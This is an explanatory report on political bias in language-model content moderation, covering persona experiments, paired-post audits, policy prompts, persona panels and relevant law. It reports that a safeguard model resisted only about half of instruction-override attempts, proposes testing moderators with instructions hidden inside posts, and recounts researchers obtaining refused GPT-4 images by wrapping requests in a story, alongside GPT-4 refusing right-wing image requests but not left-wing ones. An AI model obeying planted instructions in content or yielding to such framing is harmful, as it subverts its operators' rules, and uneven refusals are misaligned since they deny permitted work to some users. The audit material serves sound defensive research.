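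Real personas may well be lopsided in this way, since a right-authoritarian label moved large models much further across the political compass than a left-libertarian label did. On general hate speech, Llama 3.1 70B's estimated baseline was close to the rate for its libertarian-left personas. The model may lean left, or its right-wing personas may just be more extreme. Llama 3.1 8B's baseline was higher than the rate for every persona group, perhaps because of the instruction to share the persona's biases.

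### Why the model can't say where the centre is

Debevc and colleagues found that a centrist persona leans towards the libertarian left much as the default does. Researchers who used such a persona as the fair midpoint would therefore find almost no leaning in the default.

Debevc and colleagues point out that there is no reason to assume the centre of the political compass matches the average views of the public, which differ between countries and have changed since the questionnaire appeared in 2001.

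Even the baseline may depend on hints about who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested this with 500 partisan survey items. Right-wing cues in the prompt moved the models' answers to the right about eight times as far as left-wing cues moved them to the left, and the imbalance appeared in every model. One explanation is that models treat an unidentified tester as left-leaning and already shift their answers to the left. Another is that the answers are already so far left that they have little room to move further. If the first explanation is right, the test itself produces part of the measured default. Researchers who want to know how a moderation system leans should therefore measure the baseline with the exact prompt that the system uses.

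### The ChatGPT study of 2023

The best-known attempt to place a default between two personas concerned opinions, not moderation. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, compared ChatGPT's ordinary answers to the Political Compass Test with its answers as a Democrat and as a Republican. They scored each answer from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). Answers to the same statement varied a good deal from run to run, so they collected 100 rounds for each role and shuffled the statements every time. They then averaged the answers, using 1,000 bootstrap samples, and fitted a line across the 62 statements:

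default answer = β₀ + β₁ × persona's answer

They expected an unbiased model to have a β₁ of about zero for both parties. The table gives the standardised β₁, which is the ordinary correlation.

| Persona | Correlation with the default answers |
|---|---|
| Average Democrat | 0.96 |
| Radical Democrat | 0.94 |
| Average Republican | −0.12 |
| Radical Republican | −0.86 |

The radical personas were a "dose-response" control, to check that more extreme politics changed the answers in the expected way. As a placebo, the researchers used 62 politically neutral questions, on which both parties' personas agreed strongly with the default. They repeated the main test for other countries, and the default answers correlated at 0.97 with those of a Lula supporter in Brazil and 0.98 with those of a Labour supporter in Britain. When they tested professions, the military persona's answers were closer to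 the Democrat's than to the Republican's, although American soldiers and veterans lean Republican. Motoki and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had a significant and systematic bias to the left.

The correlation of 0.96 between the default answers and the Democrat's makes the default look more one-sided than it was. Correlation measures whether two sets of answers rise and fall together, not how close they are. The published coefficients imply that the Democrat's average answers varied nearly twice as much between statements as the Republican's. A respondent exactly halfway between the two on every statement would therefore correlate at roughly 0.85 to 0.90 with the Democrat and only about 0.15 to 0.6 with the Republican. The default's correlation with the Republican was −0.12, which is below that range, so the default was closer to the Democrat than to the Republican.

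The averages are easier to interpret. The main text gives them for ten statements, chosen because their default answers varied the most or the least. On all ten, the average default answer was closer to the Democrat's than to the Republican's. On five of them, it was about two thirds of the way from the Republican's answer to the Democrat's.

### Objections and a second attempt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised the study in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, published in AI Snake Oil. The University of East Anglia had announced it as a test of ChatGPT version 3.5, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the researchers had used text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT did not run on. When they put the 62 statements to ChatGPT directly, GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 and GPT-3.5 on 33. They also objected that the model itself had generated both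 the partisan answers and the "neutral" questions.

The most damaging objection is that the order of the parties in the prompt can change the model's own answers. A single prompt contained dozens of statements and asked for three answers to each: the model's own, an average Democrat's and an average Republican's. Colin Fraser found that when he put the Republican before the Democrat, the model's own answers agreed with the Republican's most of the time. Neither repeating the test 100 times nor shuffling the statements can remove this error, because the parties stay in the same order in every run.

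The refusals matter less for moderation, because a moderation system has to label every post. A forced choice is realistic there if it is about the post and not economic policy.

In a later study, *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025), the team compared GPT-4 with real people instead of Democrat and Republican personas. They had GPT-4 answer a Pew Research Center survey 200 times as an average American, then compared its answers with those of left-wing Americans, whom they identified by warm feelings towards Joe Biden and cold feelings towards Donald Trump. Across 19 questions, the model's answers rose by 0.75 points for each one-point rise in the left-wing Americans' answers. For real average Americans, the slope was only 0.45. The researchers took this as evidence that the model leans further left than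 the public.

The slopes make that evidence look stronger than it is. The left-wing pattern explained 54% of the variance in GPT-4's answers and 63% in the real average American's, so the public's answers followed that pattern slightly more closely than GPT-4's did. GPT-4's slope was steeper because its answers varied more from question to question, while averaging thousands of people who disagree pulls every answer towards the middle. The study also no longer measured GPT-4's default answers, because "an average American" is itself a persona.

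Another of its tests is closer to moderation. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for images on political themes, it refused some from a right-wing perspective and none from a left-wing one. They then got the refused images by putting the requests inside a story, and saw nothing apparently offensive in them. The themes were the same for both perspectives, so the refusals are evidence of unequal treatment regardless of where the political centre is.

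### Changing only the name of the group

A paired-post test uses the same principle and needs no persona. If the rules protect both parties equally, swapping the party named in a post should not change the label.

Rozado (2023), in *Danger in the Machine*, ran this kind of comparison on OpenAI's automated moderation system, which flagged negative comments about some groups but allowed identical comments about others. The groups it protected most were generally those that the left regards as disadvantaged. The report, as quoted by TechStory, adds that the system was more permissive of negative comments about conservatives and Republicans than about liberals and Democrats. This is the most direct evidence of a default political leaning in a moderation system, but it is old. Rozado tested the system as it stood in January 2023, according to the Manhattan Institute, which published the report.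 The system was also trained specifically to detect violations of OpenAI's policy, so the result may not hold for a general language model that follows a written prompt.

A more recent incident shows how hard it is to explain such a difference. ChatGPT warned users that links to WinRed, a Republican fundraising site, might be unsafe, but gave no such warning for ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart. OpenAI blamed a technical glitch, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026). The treatment was unequal whatever the cause, but one pair of websites isn't enough to establish whether a system generally favours one party.

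Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, carried out a much larger test, though it covered identity groups and not parties. They took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a published test suite, and filled each with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Four recent models then labelled every version. To measure unequal treatment, Wang and Song calculated each group's excess error:

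excess error = average over all templates of (error for this group − mean error for the other six groups)

An error counts as 1 and a correct label as 0. If a model misses the version about women and catches the other six, that template adds 1 to the sum for women. If it misses all seven, the template adds nothing, because the sentence was equally hard whichever group it named.

All four models were at least 95% accurate when hateful and harmless posts counted equally. Yet changing only the group that a hateful template was about changed the label on 10.5% of templates in Tencent's Hy4 Preview and 6.2% in DeepSeek Flash, compared with 0.9% in the most consistent model. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. A model with good overall accuracy may therefore still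 treat political groups unequally.

The models' explanations suggest how this happened. In 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women and caught for another group, it described the statement about women as personal dislike or as aimed at one individual, and the same words about the other group as an attack on a protected group. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap. A model could make the same distinction between parties, calling an insult to one "political criticism" and an insult to the other "hate". Reading the explanations for both halves of a pair would reveal this, although those explanations may not describe how the model reached its decision.

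Wang and Song also found that the models wrongly flagged harmless posts more often for some groups than for others, mostly because only some groups' test posts included slurs that members use among themselves. Most of the difference disappeared when they compared identical sentences. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, used 34 pairs of neutral sentences to avoid the same problem. The Queensland team did not pair its political posts in this way.

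Pairing political posts takes care. If a post says that Republicans lied about the 2020 election, swapping the party produces a different factual claim, and the model may have good reason to judge it differently. Party nicknames also rarely have an exact counterpart on the other side. The safest templates leave out events, leaders and policies.

Suppose a model judges 1,000 pairs and gives both versions the same label in 940. In the other 60, it flags only the Democratic version 45 times and only the Republican version 15 times. If the model had no leaning, those 60 pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. The net difference is 30 posts per 1,000, which is small enough to go unnoticed in an overall accuracy score.

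### Different systems on the same posts

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. They combined the names of 125 groups, including 17 ideological ones, with the same hateful phrases and recorded a hate score from 0 to 1 for each sentence. For hateful sentences about "woke people", the average score ranged from 0.417 in OpenAI's moderation service to 0.943 in Mistral's, so a platform's choice of system can greatly change how the same content is scored.

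This range looks like a political disagreement, but much of it is a difference in general strictness. The table compares the score for "woke people" with each system's average for all 125 groups, for four of the seven systems:

| System | "Woke people" | All groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 0.739 | 0.797 | −0.058 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.569 | −0.105 |
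| Google's Perspective | 0.508 | 0.514 | −0.006 |

Mistral's service gave attacks on "woke people" exactly its usual score. GPT-4o scored them noticeably lower than its average, but that isn't evidence of a right-wing leaning, because the seven systems together also gave low scores to attacks on ideological groups in general (0.557, compared with 0.786 for race). Finding a leaning would require comparing left-wing and right-wing groups within the same system, and the study's main results include no comparison of Democrats with Republicans.

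The same score can also lead to different decisions in different systems. OpenAI's service appeared to flag posts that scored above about 0.40, while Mistral's required 0.629. In the general-purpose language models, the score at which a post was labeled "hateful" varied with the group it attacked. A paired test should therefore compare the final labels as well as the scores.

Choosing the right counterpart is a problem here too. Mistral's service gave positive sentences about "alt-right members" an average score of 0.957, while GPT-4o gave them 0. Positive sentences about "commies" scored below 0.035. Mistral's higher score for the alt-right may reflect that movement's close ties to white nationalism rather than harsher treatment of the right, since a moderator might reasonably see praise for it as support for a hateful movement. "Democrats" and "Republicans" make a much better pair because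 most rules protect both or neither.

### Changing or reading the model itself

Partisan training text can give a moderation model a leaning without any persona. In 2023, Shangbin Feng and colleagues trained language models further on left-wing or right-wing news and social media, then turned them into hate-speech detectors. The left-leaning versions were better at catching hate against minorities such as Black and LGBTQ+ people, while the right-leaning versions were better at catching hate against men and white people. Because the researchers controlled the partisan text, they could attribute the difference to training. The experiment does not establish that any commercial model has acquired a leaning this way.

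Other researchers look for politics in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In 2025, Junsol Kim and colleagues had three open models write in the voices of American lawmakers. They found that activations in certain parts of the models predicted how liberal or conservative each lawmaker was, and that changing these activations shifted the politics of what the models wrote. Debevc and colleagues describe mixed results overall from attempts to steer models by further training or through their activations.

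This method starts from personas, but researchers could then apply it to a model without one. Finding a left-right direction inside a model would show only that it can represent the difference between the two sides, as any model trained on political news should. To test whether the direction affects moderation, researchers would need to suppress it while the model, without a persona, labels paired posts. If this removed a gap between how the model labels attacks on Democrats and attacks on Republicans, politics would be a likely cause of the gap.

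### Tests of even-handedness in conversation

AI companies have put more effort into testing chatbots' political conversations. In late 2025, Anthropic published a test of whether its model Claude helped both sides of a dispute equally well. It used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as requests for an argument from each side. OpenAI tested ChatGPT with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded with varying degrees of political slant. Both companies used a language model to grade the answers, so a leaning in the grader could hide the same leaning in the model being graded.

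Neither test required a model to decide whether a post broke a rule. A model could write equally persuasive essays for both parties and still flag insults to one party more often than insults to the other. But Anthropic's test would be easy to adapt by replacing each pair of essay requests with a pair of posts to moderate.

Among independent tests, the one by Osman and colleagues uses the most realistic material. They showed nine models their collection of politicians' posts without assigning a persona, and asked in seven ways whether each model supported or opposed them. They discarded posts on which a model's answers conflicted. Most models tended to support posts from Ukrainian political groups and oppose those from Russia's ruling party. This is good evidence of the models' opinions, but not of how they moderate. To link the two, researchers would need to ask the same models which of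 those posts break a hate-speech rule.

### Unequal removals and unequal treatment

The removal counts that people often treat as evidence of a platform's political bias can differ because one side breaks the rules more often. Suppose left-wing and right-wing users each write 10,000 posts, and 300 of the left's posts and 600 of the right's break the rules. A system that treats both sides equally, catching 80% of violations from each and removing no posts that follow the rules, would remove 240 posts from the left and 480 from the right.

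Equal totals can hide bias in the same way. If the system caught 80% of the left's violations and only 40% of the right's, it would remove 240 posts from each side. The totals would match even though the system was twice as likely to catch a violation by the left.

Rates of abuse do seem to differ between left and right. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) found that toxic content was more common in right-leaning election posts than in left-leaning ones on most issues, but that hateful content was about equally intense on both sides. *F*** You Biden* (2026), a study of X, found that posts by Republicans were more toxic than posts by Democrats, but that posts by Democrats attracted more toxic replies. Users in both parties were also more toxic when replying to the other party than to their own. A platform's removal figures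 could therefore be quite different depending on whether they count original posts or replies.

If the program that scores toxicity is stricter with one side, that side will appear to break the rules more often, which introduces the same bias that researchers are trying to rule out. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues reduced this problem in a 2024 study of 9,000 politically active Twitter accounts from the 2020 election. Accounts that had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those that had shared a pro-Biden one. But the pro-Trump accounts had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people, or Republicans alone, rated the sites. A politically neutral policy against misinformation would therefore have suspended more pro-Trump accounts.

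That result undermines the argument that unequal suspensions show bias, but it doesn't establish that Twitter was neutral, because Twitter could also have applied its rules unevenly. The study concerned misinformation, where people can rate the reliability of a news site. Hate speech has no such outside measure, and people on the two sides disagree more about what counts as hate speech.

Removal records are also grouped by the author's party, whereas the persona experiments group posts by the party they target. People on the right presumably write most of the attacks on the left, so a model that was stricter about attacks on Democrats would remove more posts by Republicans, even if it never saw who wrote them. To distinguish this bias from a difference in how users behave, a platform could draw random samples of removed and untouched posts and have reviewers from both parties judge them under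 the written rules, without seeing the authors' names or the model's decisions. It could then compare how often the model missed violations and how often it removed permitted posts, both by the author's party and by the target's.

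## What the findings mean for platforms that use these models

The persona experiments mainly give platforms a reason to be careful about the instructions their models receive. No source found shows a platform moderating posts with the Queensland personas, and the University of Queensland announcement names no company that does. But a description of a viewpoint could reach a moderation system in several other ways. Remedies exist, but researchers have tested most of them on problems other than political bias.

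### How a persona could enter a moderation system

The most direct way to give the model a political viewpoint is through the system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator writes and users normally don't see. An operator could add a viewpoint deliberately, or accidentally, by asking the model to judge posts "as our readers would". The company that supplies the model may also place confidential instructions above the operator's (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, *Alignment Inertia*, 2026), in which case the platform would not know every instruction its model had been given.

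In one documented case, an owner changed a model's political answers, though the model was a chatbot and not a moderation system. In July 2025, Elon Musk's Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic, and the next day's version named low birth rates instead. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* recounts the episode and attributes Grok's shift to the right mostly to further training. If a platform changed its moderation model through further training, the change would not be visible in the prompt.

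Reddit's Rules Hub already supports community-specific moderation, using rules written by volunteers rather than personas. The difference can be small, since a rule against "posts that our members would find disloyal" requires the model to predict how a group of partisans would react, much as the Queensland prompt did. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) goes further in simulation, having a moderator model consult "community agents", personas built from background information about marginalised groups.

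*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) proposes filters fitted to a single user. These filters would do less harm than a biased removal if each user chose their own, because a post hidden from one person would stay visible to everyone else.

Political bias from personas is hardest to detect when it enters a moderation system through training data. Gajewska and colleagues built an annotation platform on which personas label posts in place of humans. *PersonaHate* (2026) uses personas to generate posts, has six models vote on the labels, and turns the results into training data. If a company trained a classifier on such labels, the personas' judgements would carry over into it, but an auditor who read the finished system's instructions would find nothing political. Both are research projects, and neither shows that a platform has trained a classifier this way.

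Information about a post's author can also affect moderation. The example prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the account's name, biography and stated country. A biography often reveals someone's politics, though including one doesn't give the model a persona. In the Spanish study of party leaders, adding a politician's name changed how partisan personas judged a post. Nobody appears to have tested whether a partisan biography changes how a model without a persona moderates.

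### Why the test results don't scale up

In the general hate-speech test by Civelli and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B flagged 36.7% of posts when given libertarian-left personas and 31.5% when given authoritarian-right ones. Hateful posts are much rarer on a real platform than in the test set, so this difference doesn't mean that a platform with a billion posts a day would see 52 million extra flags.

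The number of extra flags depends on that share, here called p:

extra flags per post = p × (difference in recall) + (1 − p) × (difference in false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the model flags. The published figures put the difference in recall at 9.7 percentage points and the difference in false-positive rate at about 4. Keeping those differences fixed and changing only p gives:

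| Share of posts that are hateful | Extra hateful posts flagged per 10,000 | Extra harmless posts flagged per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (the test set) | 210 | 310 |
| 1% | 10 | 395 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 400 |

When hateful posts are rare, almost all of the stricter persona's extra flags are mistakes. On the test set, a platform could defend using that persona because it caught more abuse. But if only 0.1% of posts were hateful, it would catch one more hateful post for every 400 harmless ones it flagged.

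The lower rows assume that the model would flag about a fifth of ordinary harmless posts, as it did with the harmless posts in the test. No platform could run such a system, so these rows are not forecasts. The harmless posts in the test come from collections that researchers built to study abuse, so they probably include far more angry and borderline material than an ordinary feed. If the gap between the personas on ordinary harmless posts were 0.04 percentage points instead of 4, the stricter persona would add about 4 wrong flags per 10,000 posts rather than 400. A platform can find its actual gap only by running both prompts on a random sample of its own posts.

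### Written policies

A policy prompt is the obvious safeguard against personas because it gives the model a rule to apply instead of a person to imitate. In October 2025 OpenAI released two models, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, built to read a developer's policy each time they judge a post (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). OpenAI and ROOST, an organisation that promotes open-source safety tools, also published advice on writing such policies (OpenAI, *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025).

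The extra training raised accuracy in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), where the larger model got 46.3% of test items entirely correct, compared with 32.5% for the general model from which OpenAI made it. The test was demanding because each item came with several policies, and a mistake on any of them counted as failure. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled posts can still do better. OpenAI tested fairness with BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, but reports no test of how the models treat attacks on political groups.

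In the same report, OpenAI tested whether a user's message could override a higher-ranking instruction. The smaller safeguard model resisted only 51% of these attempts, and the general model it is based on resisted 64%. Someone could therefore try adding an instruction to a post that asks the moderation model to read it as a sympathetic partisan would. OpenAI ran the test in a chat setting, for which it doesn't recommend the safeguard models, so the success rate in moderation may differ.

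*CoPE* (2025) uses a more direct method to make a small model follow the policy it is given, training it on policies that define the same kind of harm in different ways. Each policy has a definition, a list of what breaks it, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples. A model that relied on one fixed idea of hate speech would do badly in this training, because the right answer changes with the policy.

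Models without such training may keep to their own standards. Barreto and colleagues had two small models, one of them Llama 3.1 8B, label 500 posts "remove" or "allow" with no policy. They then tested whether a more permissive policy changed each model's "remove" decisions and whether a stricter one changed its "allow" decisions. The policies changed 48% to 73% of those decisions. When a model kept its original answer, it usually did so with high confidence.

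The permissive policy still banned explicit dehumanisation, so some of the posts that the models kept removing probably deserved it, and the remaining cases don't show that the models disobeyed the policy. A further test has the same problem. After the researchers trained Llama on examples of the stricter policy, it changed its decision on at least 75% of the hateful and offensive posts that it had originally allowed, but on only 5% of those labelled neither hateful nor offensive. Leaving the second group alone looks like good moderation, yet the study's measure counts it as resistance. Still, the experiment shows that a platform can't assume a new policy will take full effect.

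A model can also be far too strict even when it has a clear policy. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite definitions of hate speech, offensive speech and normal speech. Of the non-hateful posts that mentioned a protected group, the model labelled 40.9% as hate speech. The rate was 14% for posts about women and 61% for posts about Black people, although both of these figures are based on fewer than 30 posts each.

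They then had a stronger model study the mistakes and write ten additional rules. The moderating model had to check the exceptions before the prohibitions and name the rule it used. This cut the error rate to 16.8%, and the rules also helped two other models. On a second collection, which had only 27 relevant posts, the rate rose from 7.4% to 18.5%, a difference of three posts. One advantage of this method is that people can read the rules and object to them. The rules still come from labelled examples, so any political slant among the labellers could end up in them.

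Even a careful policy leaves some cases unclear. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audited four moderation systems on slurs that members of a group use among themselves. The policy for Google's ShieldGemma lists racial slurs as violations but permits positive references to a protected group. A friendly post containing a reclaimed slur fits both descriptions, so the model could apply either rule.

Written policies are still the best starting point, because they give each post a right answer that people can check. But it is unknown how well they keep a political persona from changing a model's judgments. We found no study that tests how a model given both a persona and a detailed policy judges attacks on political groups.

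### Panels of opposed personas

If a left-wing persona and a right-wing persona err in opposite directions, a platform might combine their votes. For example, a hypothetical platform allows rude remarks about parties but prohibits threats. It takes one vote from each persona and a third from the same model without a persona, and the majority decides.

| Post | Correct decision | Left-wing persona | Right-wing persona | No persona | Majority |
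|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude remark about Democrats | Keep | Remove | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Rude remark about Republicans | Keep | Keep | Remove | Keep | Keep |
| Threat against Democrats | Remove | Remove | Keep | Remove | Remove |
| Threat against Republicans | Remove | Keep | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| Post that quotes a slur to condemn it | Keep | Remove | Remove | Remove | Remove |

The vote cancels the partisan errors in the first four rows but can't correct the error in the last row, because all three members misread the quotation in the same way.

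The panel also reaches the same decision as the model without a persona in every row, at three times the cost. When the two partisans disagree, the third vote decides. If the model has a default leaning, the panel's decisions will reflect it in the cases where politics matters most. Dropping the third vote and removing a post only when both partisans agree would avoid this, but it would leave both threats up.

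Shared errors are common even among models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. To find out how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used this formula, where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)φ]

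The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items. On one of the three sets of sentences, the panel was right 77.7% of the time, while its best member was right 84.2% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that mixing model families did not make errors independent when every model received the same prompt.

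Personas played by one model should overlap even more, and the Queensland figures suggest that they do. When two personas disagree on a yes-or-no label, exactly one of them is wrong. Llama 3.1 70B's personas were wrong on about 22% of the general posts, but two from different quadrants disagreed on only 7.7%. This implies an error correlation of about 0.77. A panel of such personas would be worth at most 1/0.77, or about 1.3, independent votes, however many a platform added. Some of the shared "errors" probably come from doubtful labels, so the true correlation may be lower.

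Panels look more useful for political posts, where personas from opposite sides disagreed 30% of the time and the same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.4. A panel might therefore work best if the platform sends a post to a human moderator when opposed personas disagree about it, instead of letting a vote decide.

### Error rates, human review and published instructions

A platform can't tell whether a remedy for bias has worked unless it reports errors separately for each target group, though such reporting does not itself remove bias. Debevc and colleagues found that, without personas, Gemma 3 27B caught 96% of the hateful posts about LGBTQ+ people but only 59% of those about women. A single overall figure would have hidden that gap. They say that claims about harm to particular groups would also need matched posts.

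An audit for political bias has to cover the whole moderation system. OpenAI says that its reasoning model is too slow and expensive to run on all content, so smaller classifiers first select what it will assess. If a platform did the same and its first classifier missed attacks on one party, those posts would never reach the language model, and an audit of that model alone would not detect the problem.

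Human reviewers can correct a model's mistakes, but they may also defer to it. Li and colleagues had 50 people judge disputes between customers and businesses on a Chinese review platform. Some participants also saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI, but that the researchers had prepared from real moderators' work. The suggestions reduced most of the participants' biases towards the more powerful party, but strengthened one and introduced another. The disputes were not political, and the suggestions were probably better than a model's own would be. As a precaution, platforms could have reviewers record their own decision before they see the model's.

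Appeals correct only mistakes that someone notices and challenges. An author whose post is removed has a reason to appeal, but the target of an attack that stays up may never learn that the system reviewed it. A model that under-protects one party's supporters may therefore have few successful appeals and appear to perform well. Platforms also need to check random samples of the posts they left up.

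If a platform published its model's instructions, outsiders could run the same prompt on their own test posts. OpenAI did something similar in March 2026, when it released ready-made policy prompts for protecting teenagers (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). Readers of a published prompt could immediately see an explicit persona, but not a political leaning from training or a supplier's confidential instructions. Publication would also help some users word their abuse to avoid the rules. A platform worried about evasion could give the full text to independent auditors and publish a version without the examples.

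The model's own explanations are a poor substitute for any of this. OpenAI warns that the safeguard models' reasoning can contain invented material, including statements that don't match the policy the models were asked to apply.

### Can an arbiter be neutral?

The Queensland researchers conclude that "neutral arbiters" should oversee high-stakes moderation. A serious objection is that no rule on hate speech is neutral. In one policy quoted in *Policy Over Purpose*, the hate category lists race, gender, religion and several other traits, but not political party, while the harassment category covers "any target". This distinction involves a judgment about whether people attacked for the party they chose deserve the same protection as people attacked for their race. An arbiter has to accept or reject that judgment before ruling on any post.

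Brookings makes the same argument about chatbots, citing Stanford researchers who point out that even moderate positions are political, and concludes that true neutrality cannot be achieved. It also warns that calls for neutrality can serve a political agenda. The Trump administration's order on "woke AI" requires ideological neutrality from models that the government buys, but its examples of ideological bias include systemic racism and unconscious bias. Supporters of the order see those ideas as contested doctrines that a neutral model should not assume, while critics say that excluding them is just as political.

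The objection shows that no arbiter is without a position, but not that all moderation is equally partisan. A platform can choose a contestable rule and still apply it evenly. A paired-post test can check whether it does, and people who disagree about the rule can still agree that a system broke it.

Even-handedness has limits because people may disagree about which groups count as counterparts. The Queensland recommendation is therefore most useful as a procedural requirement that people from both sides choose and label the test posts.

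### An acceptance test

Before a platform lets a model act on political posts, the platform or an outside auditor could run this test:

1. Fix the complete system, including the model version, every instruction, any first-stage classifier and any account information that the model sees.
2. Write down whether the rules protect political groups, and have reviewers from both sides label the test posts under those rules.
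3. Run matched pairs of posts without a persona, half of them abuse and half angry but permitted criticism. Report missed abuse and wrongful flags separately for each political target.
4. Repeat the run with a left-wing and then a right-wing persona added, while the written rules stay in place. Then hide similar instructions inside the posts. Decisions that the rules settle should not change.
5. Have reviewers check random samples of live posts, including those that the system left alone.
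6. Set the largest acceptable differences before seeing the results, and repeat the test whenever any part of the system changes.

The third step needs a large number of posts. If the model labels the two halves differently in 6% of pairs, testing 1,000 pairs gives a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points for the net difference between the parties. Reducing that to 1 point takes about 2,300 pairs.

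An international platform should also test for political bias beyond the American left and right. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports on an Oversight Board study of ten commercial models. The models were much more willing to write criticism of authorities in countries such as Britain, Japan and the United States than in countries that punish such criticism, such as China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. The Board asked for pamphlets and limericks, not moderation decisions, and could not determine the cause of the difference. Even so, a platform would be prudent to include matched posts about different governments in its tests.

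### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates how platforms make and explain moderation decisions. It has applied to platforms generally since February 2024, with lighter duties for small companies. Article 14 requires platforms to describe their moderation tools, including algorithmic decision-making, in their terms, and to enforce those terms objectively and with regard for users' fundamental rights. Article 15 requires them to report on their automated moderation, with indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. When a platform removes or demotes a user's post, Article 17 requires it to give the user its reasons and disclose any use of automation in the decision.

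Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which platforms may not fully automate. People who reported a post can also challenge a decision to leave it up, which partly addresses the weakness of appeals by authors. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess risks to free expression and elections each year, including risks from their moderation systems, and pay for independent audits.

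None of these articles bans personas or requires platforms to report error rates by political target. A platform could therefore report that its system is accurate overall without disclosing how it treats attacks on each party. But a hidden partisan instruction would be hard to reconcile with the duty to enforce terms objectively, and the largest platforms would have reason to include it in their risk assessments.

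American federal law takes a different approach. The July 2025 order that Brookings discusses covers language models that federal agencies buy and does not regulate how private platforms moderate. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from most lawsuits over their decisions to remove or keep users' posts. The First Amendment also limits what the government can require of them.

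Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 to restrict political moderation. The Texas law bars the largest platforms from removing posts because of the viewpoint they express, and Florida's limits action against political candidates and news organisations. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without a final ruling on either law. But the majority said that choosing which posts to include in a feed is expressive activity, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve its own idea of political balance. That reasoning makes a general duty of political neutrality difficult to defend, but platforms still need to follow the litigation in both states.

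State disclosure laws have also faced legal challenges. California's 2022 law, under which Reddit filed the account of its rules, required large platforms to report how they handle categories such as hate speech and extremism. X sued on free-speech grounds, and in a 2025 settlement the state agreed not to enforce those requirements. American users who suspect political bias may therefore have fewer official figures to consult than European users, and may have to rely on what platforms publish voluntarily and on tests by outside researchers.
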